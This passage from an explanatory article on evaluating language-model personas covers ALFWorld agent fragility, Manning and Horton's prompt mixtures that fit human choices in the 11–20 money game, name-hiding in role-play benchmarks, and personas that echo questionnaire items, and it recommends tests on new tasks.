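These models date from 2023 and early 2024. The published version added GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and an online shopping task, but no 2026 study seems to repeat the main variations on current models. Newer ALFWorld experiments often keep the most important condition fixed. In *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), for instance, every method gets an example of the same type as the task. A good starting point for a retest would be the prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), which has instructions and a list of the available commands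 instead of solved examples.

Recent results suggest that some of the fragility remains. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B completed 61% of tasks with ReAct, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept repeating commands in a form the simulator didn't recognise. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) found that two-object tasks were the hardest type for all three models it tested, and the best model solved 58.8% of them with ReAct. Neither result shows how mismatched examples would affect the models.

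### "You always pick N"

Sensitivity to surface form is a weakness in a model, but a designer can create a different weakness by adjusting a prompt until the model's output matches human data. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) shows how this happens, using a game devised by Arad and Rubinstein. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

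The game shows how many steps ahead a player thinks. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, one who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, and one who expects 19 asks for 18. Most people in the original experiment chose 17 or 18. GPT-4o, without special instructions, chose 19 in 87% of runs.

To imitate the human players, Manning and Horton wrote a list of candidate prompts and recorded how GPT-4o played with each one. They then looked for the mixture of prompts closest to the human results:

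minimise *d*(*P*, Σ *w*ₖ*Q*ₖ), with every *w*ₖ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ₖ = 1.

Here *P* is the distribution of human choices, *Q*ₖ is the model's distribution with prompt *k*, *w*ₖ is the share of agents that get that prompt, and *d* measures the distance between distributions.

One list contained ten prompts of the form "You always pick N", one for each number from 11 to 20. If 32% of people chose 17, giving 32% of agents the prompt "You always pick 17" reproduces that figure, and the same works for every other number. The list can therefore fit any distribution of human choices perfectly, so the fit doesn't explain why people chose the numbers they did.

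The problem appears when the rules change. In the "costless" version, anyone who asks for less than 20 receives 17 shekels, plus the bonus if they undercut the other player by one. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. The table shows the choices as rounded percentages.

| Players | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original game | 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
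| People, costless version | 16 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| People, cycle version | 7 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| "You always pick N", every version | 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

People moved towards 19, but the agents couldn't. On both new versions, the agents' predictions were worse than those of GPT-4o without any special instructions. An agent can't follow the instruction "You always pick 17" in a game with numbers from 1 to 10.

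Holding back half of the original players for testing would not have exposed the fault, because both halves played the same game and would have made similar choices. The test data have to come from a different game. Chen and colleagues' survey simulations had a related weakness, since a model could come close to the overall spread of answers while predicting individuals badly.

### Prompts based on a theory

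Manning and Horton's other main list described ways of thinking. The fitted mixture gave 47% of agents a prompt to vary between thinking one, two and three steps ahead, and 34% a prompt to vary between zero and five steps. Most of the rest chose low numbers at random or took the largest guaranteed amount. These instructions don't mention a particular number to pick. An agent that thinks two steps ahead picks 18 in the original game and can work out that it should pick 8 when the numbers run from 1 to 10.

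The researchers measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where *P*(*x*) is the share of people who chose *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the share of agents who did. It is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when people often make a choice that agents almost never make. The theory-based mixture reduced the error from 2.7 to 0.3 on the original game. With the same weights, the error fell from 0.93 to 0.15 on the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 on the cycle version.

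More familiar personas, though vivid, failed even on the original game, perhaps because nothing about them bore on the choice. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar and had an error of 2.16, and the best mixture of Myers–Briggs personality types had an error of 2.36. Both kinds of agent mostly asked for 19, as the model did by default.

The costless and cycle versions were not completely independent tests. Arad and Rubinstein had already used all three versions to conclude that people think between zero and three steps ahead, and Manning and Horton knew this when they wrote their prompts. Their new experiments are stronger evidence. For these, they wrote four new games, fixed the prompts and weights in advance, and recruited 1,000 people, of whom 955 passed a validation check and were assigned to a game. The theory-based agents' error was 53% to 73% lower than the baseline's.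 On two of the games, these agents predicted the new players better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did.

Finally, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the theory-based agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the baseline did, and 1.38 times the probability that a Nash equilibrium did. Because the games were a random sample, the estimate applies to the whole family. It doesn't extend to other kinds of decision, and the experiment tested only GPT-4o.

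*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) had more mixed results across kinds of game. Profiles built for one family of games improved predictions in some other families and worsened them in others. Some descriptions that fitted people's past behaviour also increased the error. In games where players contribute to a common fund, saying that a person withdrew after others behaved badly helped, but saying how readily the person made commitments or gave rewards did not. Only a test on new behaviour can show whether an accurate persona improves predictions.

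### Famous characters without their names

A new task is still a weak test if the character appears in the model's training data. When a model plays Harry Potter, it is hard to tell whether its replies draw on the description in the prompt or on the books. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restored the name in the replies before scoring them.

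Peng and Chen ran one test on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, in which a trained scoring model rates replies from 1 to 5. Hiding the name lowered GPT-4o's average score for faithfulness to the character from 2.88 to 2.79. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama 3.1 405B barely changed (2.907 and 2.913). Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. In a second benchmark, a judge model more often chose the replies written with the name visible. Peng and Chen conclude that names give models information that hides their true ability, but the scores clearly support this for only one of the three models.

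The small drops don't show that memory is unimportant either. The researchers hid only the name of the character being played, so a description of Harry Potter still mentioned Ron and Hermione, and a model could probably identify him from their names. Invented characters would be a stricter test, because no training data describe them, but testing with them would also require a new standard for what counts as a faithful reply.

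Peng and Chen also had each model answer a personality questionnaire in character, then added the resulting four-letter type to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness score from 2.80 to 2.98 on the characters they compared, while Gemini's and Llama's scores barely changed. The type came from the model's own answers, so it added no new facts about the character. Like an expert role in an open-ended request, it may have drawn out an ability the model already had. The final score was based on dialogue, so repeating the questionnaire answers could not have raised it.

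### A persona that repeats the questionnaire

Many personality tests lack this separation. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items on extraversion, and the persona description paraphrases four of them, with lines such as "You start conversations at parties." A model answers these four with 5 when playing an extravert and 1 when playing an introvert, and answers the other six with a neutral 3 in both cases. The extravert averages (4 × 5 + 6 × 3) / 10 = 3.8 and the introvert (4 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 10 = 2.2. Every extravert scores above every introvert, so the fidelity looks perfect, even though the two personas give identical answers to the other six items.

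A second questionnaire can reveal some of this. *The Personality Trap*, in which the generated descriptions echoed items from the first questionnaire, also gave the personas a Big Five test. With Llama 3.2 3B, personas that scored higher on psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and coldness, also tended to score higher on agreeableness (*r* = 0.44), whereas in people the two traits are normally negatively correlated. Re-running the original questionnaire could not have shown this mismatch.

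A different questionnaire still measures only self-description. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compared self-descriptions with performance, using personas that specified how much a person enjoys thinking and how well they resist tempting wrong answers. On the questionnaire about enjoying thought, the level of enjoyment set in the prompt explained 74% to 93% of the variation in scores. On two short sets of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all four right every time, even when the persona was supposed to be bad at them, while people averaged well below that. The model can describe an impulsive thinker without making that thinker's mistakes, at least on puzzles whose answers it can easily find or may already know.

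### Paraphrases, new tasks, hidden names and neutral prompts

Because light paraphrases made little difference in Lutz and colleagues' experiment, the wordings tested should also vary the kind of cue. Researchers should report the effect separately for each wording. Suppose a persona changes accuracy by 4, 1, −2 and 5 points under four wordings. The average is 2 points, but the standard error across wordings is about 1.6, so the persona may have no general effect. Running each prompt a thousand times would measure each change more precisely, but the differences between wordings would remain. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reported anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5.

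New tasks are most informative if researchers choose them before they start tuning and make them different in structure, as Manning and Horton did. For personality, such a task measures behaviour instead of collecting more self-ratings. *The Personality Illusion* checked how often models' trait scores predicted behaviour in the direction seen in people. The rate was 64% for Claude 3.7 and 68% for GPT-4o, neither clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, and 82% for Qwen-235B. For agents, a new task is one of a type that doesn't appear among the examples.

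Hiding a character's name works only if the model can't guess it from the description, which is easy to check by asking the model who the character is. If it answers correctly, the score can't separate role-play from memory. For questionnaires, researchers can separately score the items that the persona prompt paraphrases and those it doesn't.

Neutral prompts, such as the neutral personas in the identity experiments and the placebo in the ReAct tests, show how much of an effect comes from adding any text at all.
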